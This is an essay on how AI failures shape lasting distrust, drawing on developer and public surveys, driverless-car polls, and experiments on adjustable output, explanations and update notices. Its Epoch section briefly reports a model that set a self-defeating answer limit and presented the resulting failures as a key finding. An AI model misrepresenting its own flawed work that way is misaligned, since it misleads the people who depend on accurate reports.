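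This counts against the simple story that people see AI fail, lose trust and stop using it. If low opinions of AI usually led people to abandon it, use should have stagnated, and young people should use it least. Many of the experiments found the same gap between attitude and behaviour. But this doesn't show that people like Joan are rare, because growth in use among other people would hide them.

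### Distrust of the answers, the companies or the future

Many polls cited as evidence of distrust in AI don't measure trust in its answers. Pew asked how much confidence people had in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 59% answered "not too much" or "none", the same share as in 2024. Chatbot use grew by about half over the same period. Pew also found that 71% expected AI to make their personal information less secure.

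A person can think a company is reckless with her data and still trust its chatbot's translations. Joan, by contrast, doesn't believe the references but has nothing in particular against the company.

Fear for jobs is even less related to what happened to Joan. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in November and December 2025 and found that 64% feared AI would cause job losses. YouGov ran the survey online among people aged 16 and over, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs*. Futurum Group's *Americans Want AI to Cure Cancer* reports that only 15% of the same respondents trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used.

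*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that people who expect AI to do more of their own work also expect higher unemployment. Pessimism about AI can therefore come with a high opinion of its abilities, because someone who expects AI to take her job must think it is fairly good at the job, or that her employer thinks so. A poll that combines every kind of unease about AI will count some people who are worried by how well it works along with those who think it fails too often.

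Few current chatbot users say that the answers leave them worse informed. In Pew's survey, about three in ten adults, or roughly six in ten users, said that chatbots help keep them informed, while 5% of adults said that chatbots hurt rather than help. We can't infer much about early failures from this, because the people who were most badly misinformed may have stopped using chatbots.

Americans are also more pessimistic about AI than people in most countries. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which collects surveys from more than 30 countries, finds that majorities in most of them think AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, though people in North America and Europe are more sceptical. So Pew's figures are a poor guide to how people elsewhere feel about AI.

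### Developers keep using what they distrust

Software developers are a good group for studying the effects of failure because they often find out within minutes that the AI's code doesn't work. Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, has surveyed them about AI every year since 2023.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI tools | 44% | 62% | 79% | 83% |
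| View AI tools favourably | over 70% | 72% | 60% | 62% |

The figures for use up to 2025 come from Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026), and the 2026 figure comes from Ardan Labs' *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026). The 2026 figure is not fully comparable with the earlier ones because the question changed. Our World in Data notes that the 2026 question was about AI tools or agents "in your role at work", whereas earlier ones were about the development process.

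In 2025, more developers distrusted the accuracy of AI tools (46%) than trusted it (33%), according to ADTmag (2026), and 66% complained of solutions that were "almost right, but not quite". These failures clearly stand out to developers, who still remember them when surveyed. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) puts trust lower, at 29%, down from 40% in previous years. Stack Overflow says the neutral option it gave people in 2025 redistributed the answers, which may explain part of that drop.

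At least roughly a quarter of developers must have been using AI tools they distrusted in 2025. The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping* reports that 16% of developers never used AI that year and another 5% only planned to. Even if all these non-users distrusted AI, they would account for only 21 percentage points of the 46% of developers who did.

The overlap between AI use and distrust was larger in a smaller survey. The team behind Solidity, a programming language for blockchain contracts, surveyed 1,095 developers in 2025. Of these, 88% used AI at least monthly and 45% distrusted its output, so at least 33% did both.

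In its *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), Stack Overflow asked a better question, about when developers trust AI output. The answers below come from 14,304 people.

| "I trust it..." | Share |
|---|---|
| When I can easily verify the output | 48% |
| For many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16% |
| For low-risk work tasks only | 16% |
| For many tasks, including important work decisions | 7% |
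| Not for most work tasks | 12% |

The huge increase in trust that Stack Overflow describes, from 31% to more than 87% in a year, is mostly an effect of the new answer options. Stack Overflow gets the 2026 figure by adding up the first four rows, but a developer who ticked "distrust" in 2025 could tick "for low-risk work tasks only" in 2026 without changing her mind. Counting only those who trust AI for many tasks gives 23%.

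The most common answer, from nearly half of these developers, is that they use the output where they can check it. This is close to calibrated reliance, and it means a wrong answer need not drive them away. Developers can run a test in seconds, but Joan needed a trip to the archive, or at least an afternoon, to find out that her article didn't exist, so the same policy would take her much longer.

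Developers may also stay because some employers presumably expect them to use AI, and those who refuse may fall behind colleagues who use it. The survey also isn't a random sample. Frequent visitors to Stack Overflow are more likely to see it, so it may leave out many of AI's keenest users. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 64% of respondents said they visit the site less for simple questions, and anyone who has stopped visiting won't see the survey.

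People outside software also keep using AI while worrying about its mistakes. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* describes interviews that an AI interviewer held in December 2025 with tens of thousands of users of the company's chatbot, Claude, in 159 countries. Unreliability was among their top concerns, according to gentic.news' *Anthropic Survey of 80,508 Users Reveals AI's Dual Perception*. The study included only people who were using Claude at the time, so it missed anyone whom unreliability had already put off.

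### Why yearly averages can't show what a failure did

Enthusiasm fell most sharply among people learning to program. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of learners with a favourable view of AI tools fell from 72% to 53%, while the share using them rose from 63% to 73%. Stack Overflow attributes the fall to the novelty wearing off as students got inaccurate, incomplete or confusing answers.

The figures compare the people who answered in 2024 with the people who answered in 2025, so they don't show that anyone became disappointed, though that may well have happened. Suppose 100 people use a chatbot one year and 80 of them trust it. The next year, 100 new users join who are more cautious, and only 40 of them trust it. If nobody in the first group has changed their mind, the share of users who trust the chatbot has still dropped from 80% to 60%.

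The error can go the other way too. Suppose 100 people use a chatbot, 60 trust it and 40 don't, and 30 of those 40 leave after bad answers. Of the 70 who remain, 60 trust it, so the share of users who trust it has risen from 60% to 86%. A company that surveyed only its current customers would see this as a success, even though the rise came from people like Joan leaving.

For the same reason, it's hard to tell why developers who use AI daily view it more favourably than respondents overall (71% compared with 62% in 2026). Frequent use may have improved their opinion of it. They may also use it daily because they already liked it, or developers who disliked it may have stopped using it.

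Researchers can get around this only by asking the same people again. Pew may already have some of the data, because it surveys members of a standing panel repeatedly. Some of those who said in 2023 that they had used ChatGPT may also have answered in 2026. Matching their answers would show how many had stopped using it, but not what had happened in between.

### Does the public underrate what AI can do now?

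If early failures had left many people with outdated beliefs, the public should have a lower opinion of today's AI than people who work with it every day. Sacher and colleagues compared these groups in August 2026. The pollster Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults for them, and 1,334 Anthropic employees answered most of the same questions in an internal poll.

Survey respondents estimated when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional. The tasks ranged from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery. Staff and the public largely agreed about what AI could already do but disagreed about the future, with 91% of staff and 39% of the public expecting AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030.

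This is the best survey evidence against the idea that outdated beliefs about AI are widespread. Anthropic's staff have used every new model as it came out, while much of the public rarely or never uses chatbots. If most Americans were still judging AI by what it did in 2023, their answers to the questions about the present should have differed greatly from the staff's.

The agreement rules out most people being like Joan, but a minority still could be. Suppose AI can do a task and 70% of Anthropic's staff say so. If 15% of the public were like Joan and all said no, the public figure would still be 70% as long as 82% of everyone else said yes.

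The survey may also have missed some of them. Park (2026) explains in *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, a Korean summary of the work, that members of the public could answer "don't know" and that the researchers left those answers out. Between 12% and 21% of people chose that answer, depending on the question. Someone who last used a chatbot three years ago might reasonably choose it. The respondents had also signed up for an online panel, so the survey missed adults who don't use the internet.

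The survey question was also about ability, while Joan's doubts are about reliability. She could agree that AI can find references as well as a librarian and still expect it to invent one in ten. She would then give the same survey answer as Anthropic's staff but keep avoiding chatbots.

One difference about the present may matter more. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of Anthropic's staff said that it cuts the time a task takes to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of the US adults. Park reports that Sacher and colleagues think the two groups differ in their experience of what AI can do, not in their theories about the economy. People at Anthropic may have better tools, more suitable work or more practice. Whatever the reason, ordinary workers see fewer striking successes to weigh against a failure.

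Expectations can also change quickly. When Morning Consult asked 7,613 adults the same questions in late September, the share who expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39% to 44%. The rise is only weak evidence that people are keeping up with what AI does now, because the sample was new and the question was about the future.

### Driverless cars, a longer record

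Chatbots have been popular only since late 2022, but AAA, the American motoring club, has asked drivers for much longer whether they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car. Two accidents in that period might have had the same effect nationally as Joan's invented article. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona. In October 2023 a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian along a street in San Francisco after another car hit her.

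| AAA survey | Afraid to ride in a self-driving car |
|---|---|
| Early 2016 | 75% |
| Early 2017 | 78% |
| December 2017 | 63% |
| *Uber death, March 2018* | |
| Early 2019 | 71% |
| *Cruise injury, October 2023* | |
| Early 2024 | 66% |
| 2025 | about 60% |

The Uber death appears to have done lasting damage. *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (Korosec, 2018) reports that fear had dropped by 15 points during 2017, but attitudes reversed within four months. The Cars.com article *Who's Afraid of Self-Driving Cars?* puts fear at 71% the following year and reports that AAA blamed recent high-profile accidents. Fear was therefore still 8 points higher nearly a year after the death than just before it.

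The earlier surveys make this less convincing. *75% of U.S. Drivers Fear Self-Driving Cars* (Automotive Fleet, 2016) and *Majority of Americans Fear Riding in Self-Driving Cars, Poll Finds* (Gajanan, 2017) report that at least three-quarters of drivers were afraid well before the Uber death. The three surveys before the death average 72%, almost the same as the 2019 figure. The December 2017 result may have been the start of a real decline that the accident stopped, or just an unusually low reading.

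The surveys also show no clear effect from the Cruise injury. CollisionWeek's *AAA Survey Says Fear of Self-Driving Cars Persists* (2024) says that fear "has not decreased since spiking last year". But AAA published the survey with that spike in March 2023, seven months before the injury, so the injury didn't cause it. The first survey after the injury found no further rise. At most, the injury may have kept fear from falling again.

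Puma reports in *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* that fear fell to about 60% in 2025, and that the share of drivers who would trust a self-driving car rose from 9% to 13%. Fear fell only about 11 points in the six years from 2019, and the decline wasn't steady. Fear spiked in 2023, so it must have been lower at some point before then.

Waymo, which runs the largest US robotaxi service, reports in its own safety analyses that its cars are involved in roughly 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. That figure covers only one company, while AAA asks about self-driving vehicles in general. Still, the fear shared by six in ten drivers probably doesn't reflect how Waymo's cars perform today.

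Few of the people who fear driverless cars have experienced a fault in one themselves, so this may not be distrust outlasting a fault, although it looks that way. Batur and Pendyala describe a survey of 8,567 people which found that only about one American adult in fourteen had ridden in a driverless car by early 2026. The rest are judging by reputation, like the people in the experiments who thought worse of one state's algorithm because of another state's. When fear stayed high in 2019, AAA's director of automotive engineering suggested in a statement quoted by Insurance Journal (2019) that people were paying close attention to incidents, or that they were simply afraid of the unknown, which has nothing to do with failure.

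The stakes are also higher with driverless cars than with chatbots. A passenger who trusts a bad car may die, so she can reasonably demand much more evidence than Joan needs before asking a chatbot about a canal. Good evidence may also be harder for her to get. Anyone can try a chatbot at home in a minute, but most Americans can't hail a driverless taxi where they live, and a crash is far more likely to reach the news than an uneventful trip.

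## How can users and developers keep reliance in line with what a model can do now?

Whether Joan should rely on a new chatbot depends on the task. Suppose she dates old letters correctly 75% of the time and the new model does so 95% of the time. If she ignores the model, she gives up 20 percentage points of accuracy. Suppose she also reads canal company accounts correctly 75% of the time, but the model does so only 60% of the time. If she assumes the new version is good at everything and follows it on the accounts too, she loses 15 points.

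Out of 100 letters and 100 accounts, Joan would get 150 right alone. Following the model on everything would raise that to 155, and following it only on the letters would raise it to 170. Choosing which tasks to trust the model with would therefore help her more than trusting it with everything. A remedy for distrust should make people more accurate, and increasing their trust may not do that by itself.

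### When old distrust is still right

Someone who learned in 2023 not to ask a chatbot how to vote still had good reason to avoid doing so in 2026. Before the US midterm elections, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI services, using the exact wording of popular Google searches. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 13.9% of the October answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. In 5.9% of cases, the answer could have made a voter miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. If errors are independent, a voter who asks three such questions has about a one in six chance of getting at least one answer that could cause such a mistake.

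In a nonprofit's test, Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to one in three voting questions, Microsoft's Copilot to one in four and ChatGPT to one in ten. Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit says it got comparable results on the web interface (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). Another study found that nearly a third of voting answers were incomplete or outdated (Nix, 2026, *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help*), though an incomplete answer may do less harm than a wrong one.

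None of these figures come from comparing old models with new ones, so the problem may have lessened since 2023. It is still serious enough to justify distrust, especially since election offices publish the rules for free.

A high general ranking doesn't rule out a fault like this. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in October Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place on Epoch AI's index of overall ability, the same month that Claude did so badly on voting. (The chatbot in the voting test may have been running a weaker model.)

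Epoch AI also tested six models on 11 of its own tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in the October round, the two leading models met 65% of the requirements Epoch would set for an employee, but Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs produced no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about what models can do.

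Hong found that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65% in the November round, but again no model passed. So a model can improve a great deal and still not be good enough to work unsupervised.

But Epoch had already dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. An employee who had decided AI was useless for their work would be right about most of these tasks, but would still be making charts by hand.

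### What is another try worth?

Suppose Joan thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model can find sources for her reliably. Testing it takes ten minutes, and if it is reliable, it will save her 12 hours over the next year.

expected gain = 0.2 × 12 hours = 2.4 hours

After subtracting the ten minutes she spends on the test, she saves about 2 hours and 14 minutes on average. The test would be worth her time even if the chance of success were only 2%.

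The Remote Labor Index gives some idea of how often old failures go out of date. It tests AI agents on real freelance projects, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and measures how often human judges find the result at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8% in 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and in November Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. So of the projects that the best agent failed in 2025, Fable 5 could do at least about 14% and Fable 5.2 at least about 40%. Finding articles about canals is a different kind of work, but Joan's bad experience is three years old rather than one, so a 20% chance doesn't seem overly optimistic.

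The calculation above assumes that the test is accurate, but a single question may not be. Suppose a model that can do the job passes a ten-minute test 95% of the time, and one that can't passes 30% of the time by luck. If Joan then relies on a model that can't do the job, she wastes five hours. With one test, her average gain falls to 55 minutes, and after a pass she can be only 44% sure that the model can do the job. If she requires three passes, and the tests are independent, her average gain is 87 minutes even if she always spends the full half hour testing. After three passes, she can be 89% sure that the model can do the job.

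Joan should start with the request that failed, because that is the kind of task she doubts the model can do. She should then add new requests of the same kind, since a developer can fix a well-known failure, like the miscounted letters in "strawberry", without fixing the weakness that caused it.

The best requests for testing the model are ones she already knows the answers to. She could ask for articles on canals whose literature she owns, so that she can tell at once whether an answer is right, which chatbot users seldom can. The canals need to be as obscure as the ones she normally works on, because a model that finds real articles about the Suez Canal could still invent one about a lesser-known canal.

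How many test requests she needs depends on how many errors she can tolerate. A chatbot that invents one reference in ten has a 59% chance of inventing none in five requests. That chance falls to 12% for twenty requests and about 0.5% for fifty. If even one invented reference in print would embarrass her, she should keep checking every reference she puts in a footnote, whatever the test shows.

She also has to check the references herself. Hong found that the models in Epoch's trial preferred their own output to better human work, so a chatbot's assessment of its own references isn't very reliable. If the first chatbot fails, she might try a second, since Claude's and ChatGPT's error rates differed by a factor of three in the voting test.

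A pass on the task she tested is little evidence about the translations she already relies on, which a new model may do worse. She could keep a short list of requests for each kind of work, note which model answered them and when, and repeat the requests when a major new model comes out. Her local history society could share one list, so that a member who gave up years ago could look at fifty checked references before deciding whether to try again.

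### Letting people change the output

Developers can change the system Joan would come back to, even though they can't make her run a test. The remedy with the most evidence is letting people adjust the system's output.

In three experiments, Dietvorst and colleagues asked people to choose between a statistical model's forecasts and their own. Participants predicted students' scores on a maths test or ranked US states by number of airline passengers, and they earned more money for more accurate forecasts. The researchers told everyone the model's average error. If they chose the model, some participants had to use its 20 forecasts unchanged, while others could adjust them within limits.

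| Experiment | Chose the model when they couldn't change it | Chose the model when they could |
|---|---|---|
| 1: maths scores (288 people) | 32% | 73% (any 10 of the 20 forecasts); 76% (all of them, by up to 10 percentiles) |
| 2: airline passengers (1,040 people) | 47% | 77% (any 10 of the 20 forecasts); 75% (all of them, by up to 5 ranks) |
| 3: maths scores (816 people) | 47% | 71% (by up to 10 percentiles); 71% (by up to 5); 68% (by up to 2) |

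These effects are large, and the amount of control hardly mattered. People who could move a forecast by only 2 percentiles chose the model about as often as people who could move it by 10. Those with the 2-percentile limit moved forecasts by only 1.3 percentiles on average.

Using a model more didn't always make people's forecasts more accurate. In the airline experiment, people who could overrule any ten forecasts chose the model far more often than people who couldn't change anything, but their forecasts were no better overall. Some of them made large changes that made good forecasts worse, and those who turned the model down forecast especially badly. A company that counted only how many people used the model would have mistaken this for a success.

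A fourth experiment, with 818 people, tested how people respond to seeing errors. Participants made ten forecasts using an assigned method, learned how far off they had been, and then chose a method for ten more. Seeing the results made people who had to use the model's forecasts unchanged less satisfied with that method and less confident in it. This didn't happen to people who could adjust the forecasts, even though their results were, if anything, slightly worse. In the second round, 30% of those who had been able to adjust the forecasts chose to rely entirely on the model, compared with 12% of those who hadn't. People who start out with some control might be slow to notice if the system got worse, like planners who have grown used to an AI's mistakes.

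The fourth experiment also suggests that users do better with a little control than with a lot. Participants randomly assigned second-round options that included small adjustments made smaller errors than those whose options included unlimited adjustments. But changes to an essay are harder to limit than changes to a number, and Joan can already rewrite anything a chatbot gives her. The finding matters more for AI agents that carry out a whole job, such as booking a trip, where a user may have no say until the end.

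### Explaining the error

Han and Ko (2025), in *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, tested whether an explanation can restore people's trust after one mistake. In their first experiment, 189 people compared human and algorithmic financial advisers and initially favoured the algorithm. In the second, 294 people got advice over three rounds. A single error lowered their trust substantially, and a brief explanation afterwards restored 79% to 92% of the trust, satisfaction and reliance they had lost.

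It isn't clear how much of this recovery the explanation caused. One reviewer of Han and Ko's first draft noted that by the third round trust seemed to have recovered fully in every condition, so the explanation might not have mattered. The other noted that participants made hypothetical choices with nothing at stake. Han and Ko revised the paper before publication and still credit the explanations. But in the legal cases and the driving simulator, people regained trust after an error without any explanation, so some of Han and Ko's participants probably would have too.

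An explanation of a chatbot's error makes Joan's trust more accurate only if it helps her predict the next error. For example, if she learned that the chatbot couldn't search journals from before 1950, she would know which references to check. Being told only that its information had been incomplete might make her feel better about the chatbot without helping her know when to doubt it.

### Marking the doubtful answers

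A chatbot that flagged its own weak answers would spare Joan some of that guesswork. Suppose it marks 80 of its 100 answers as confident, and is right on 95% of those and 40% of the rest. Joan is right 75% of the time on her own. She would score 84% by following every answer, and 91% by following only the confident ones and working out the others herself.

This works only if the stated confidence matches the accuracy. In the betting experiment, a few confidently wrong answers lowered people's bets for the rest of the session. Researchers don't appear to have tested whether accurate confidence brings back people who have already left. Joan would have some reason to doubt the labels at first, because the invented article she got came with no sign of doubt.

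### Showing what an update changed

Joan can't tell from a notice that a model is "improved" whether it has improved at anything she needs, because progress is often uneven. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch's index for maths but scored 164 for software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. A programmer and a mathematician should therefore have reacted differently to the same announcement.

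A more useful note would list results by task. For example, it might show that invented references in local history had fallen from 9% to 1%, translations from Dutch were unchanged, and answers about court procedure had become slightly worse. Joan could check the figure for invented references in an afternoon.

The closest experiment is in *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025). Participants corrected a simulated agent that collected coloured balls on a grid while avoiding lava. After each of five rounds, the researchers offered them a new version that fitted the corrections better, but warned them that it could still score worse. One group read only a notice that the agent had changed. The other groups watched the old and new versions side by side, either on the board they had just corrected, on a random board, or on the board where the two versions' scores differed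 most.

People who saw the board with the biggest difference were significantly better at judging whether an update had helped or done harm, and were less inclined to assume it had helped. The group that read only a notice couldn't reject an update, so the fairest comparison is between the different kinds of demonstration. All the demonstrations were also much simpler than one showing how a chatbot had changed would have to be.

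A developer could copy the idea by publishing the requests on which the old and new models differ most, with both answers, and would have to include requests that the new model handles worse. Solomon and colleagues chose boards by the size of the difference, regardless of which version did better, but a marketing department would be tempted to choose requests where the new model did better. Users would also need the ordinary error rates, because the biggest differences are unusual by definition.

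### Waiting until the system is good enough

A company can also prevent some early failures by releasing a system later. Researchers don't seem to have tested whether a later release reduces distrust.

Suppose 1,000 people try a chatbot, and everyone whose first answer is wrong leaves. Those who stay save two hours a month. If the company releases it now, at 80% accuracy, 200 people leave. If the company waits six months and releases it at 95%, only 50 do. Waiting keeps 150 more users, but the other 800 miss out on a total of 9,600 saved hours. The delay makes up for those hours only if the 150 would otherwise have stayed away for at least 32 months after the better version came out. Including the six-month wait, that is a little over three years, about as long as Joan has stayed away. If most people come back within a year, the company should release the chatbot now.

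This leaves out the direct harm of wrong answers, which can justify delaying a release even if nobody's trust changes. A voter who misses a deadline because of a chatbot's wrong answer has lost her vote whether or not she learns why. A company may also not need a single release date for every feature, since it could offer translation now and hold back references until they are reliable.

### Is it right to repair trust?

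Many of these remedies could persuade people to rely on a model more than its accuracy justifies. Suppose a well-written message makes people side with a model in 80% of disagreements instead of 50%. If someone who is right 75% of the time alone uses a model that is right 95% of the time, the message raises their accuracy from 85% to 91%. With a model that is right 60% of the time, it lowers their accuracy from 67.5% to 63%. A questionnaire would show more trust in both cases. The update notice that restored people's trust in the picture experiment could, in principle, have come with a model that was no better.

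Saying nothing also has a downside, because people who left a bad model won't find out about a good one. Trying to regain their trust is easier to justify when the message directs them to evidence they can check. A company could invite former users to repeat the request that failed and try three more with known answers. If the model is still bad, many of them will see that and leave again.

Before telling users that a model has improved, developers could test the message on two randomly assigned groups, one using the improved model and one using the old model. If reliance rises equally in both groups, the message is persuading people whether or not it is true. If reliance rises only in the group with the improved model, the message is helping people notice a real change.

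That defence is weaker when people can't check the answers. As the experiments without feedback showed, people may keep relying on an adviser that is always wrong, and inviting them to try it again would only give them more wrong answers to believe. Someone else then has to check the answers and publish the results for each task and chatbot, as Innovating for the Public Good did for voting. Voters could use those results to decide which chatbot to ask, or to go straight to their election office.
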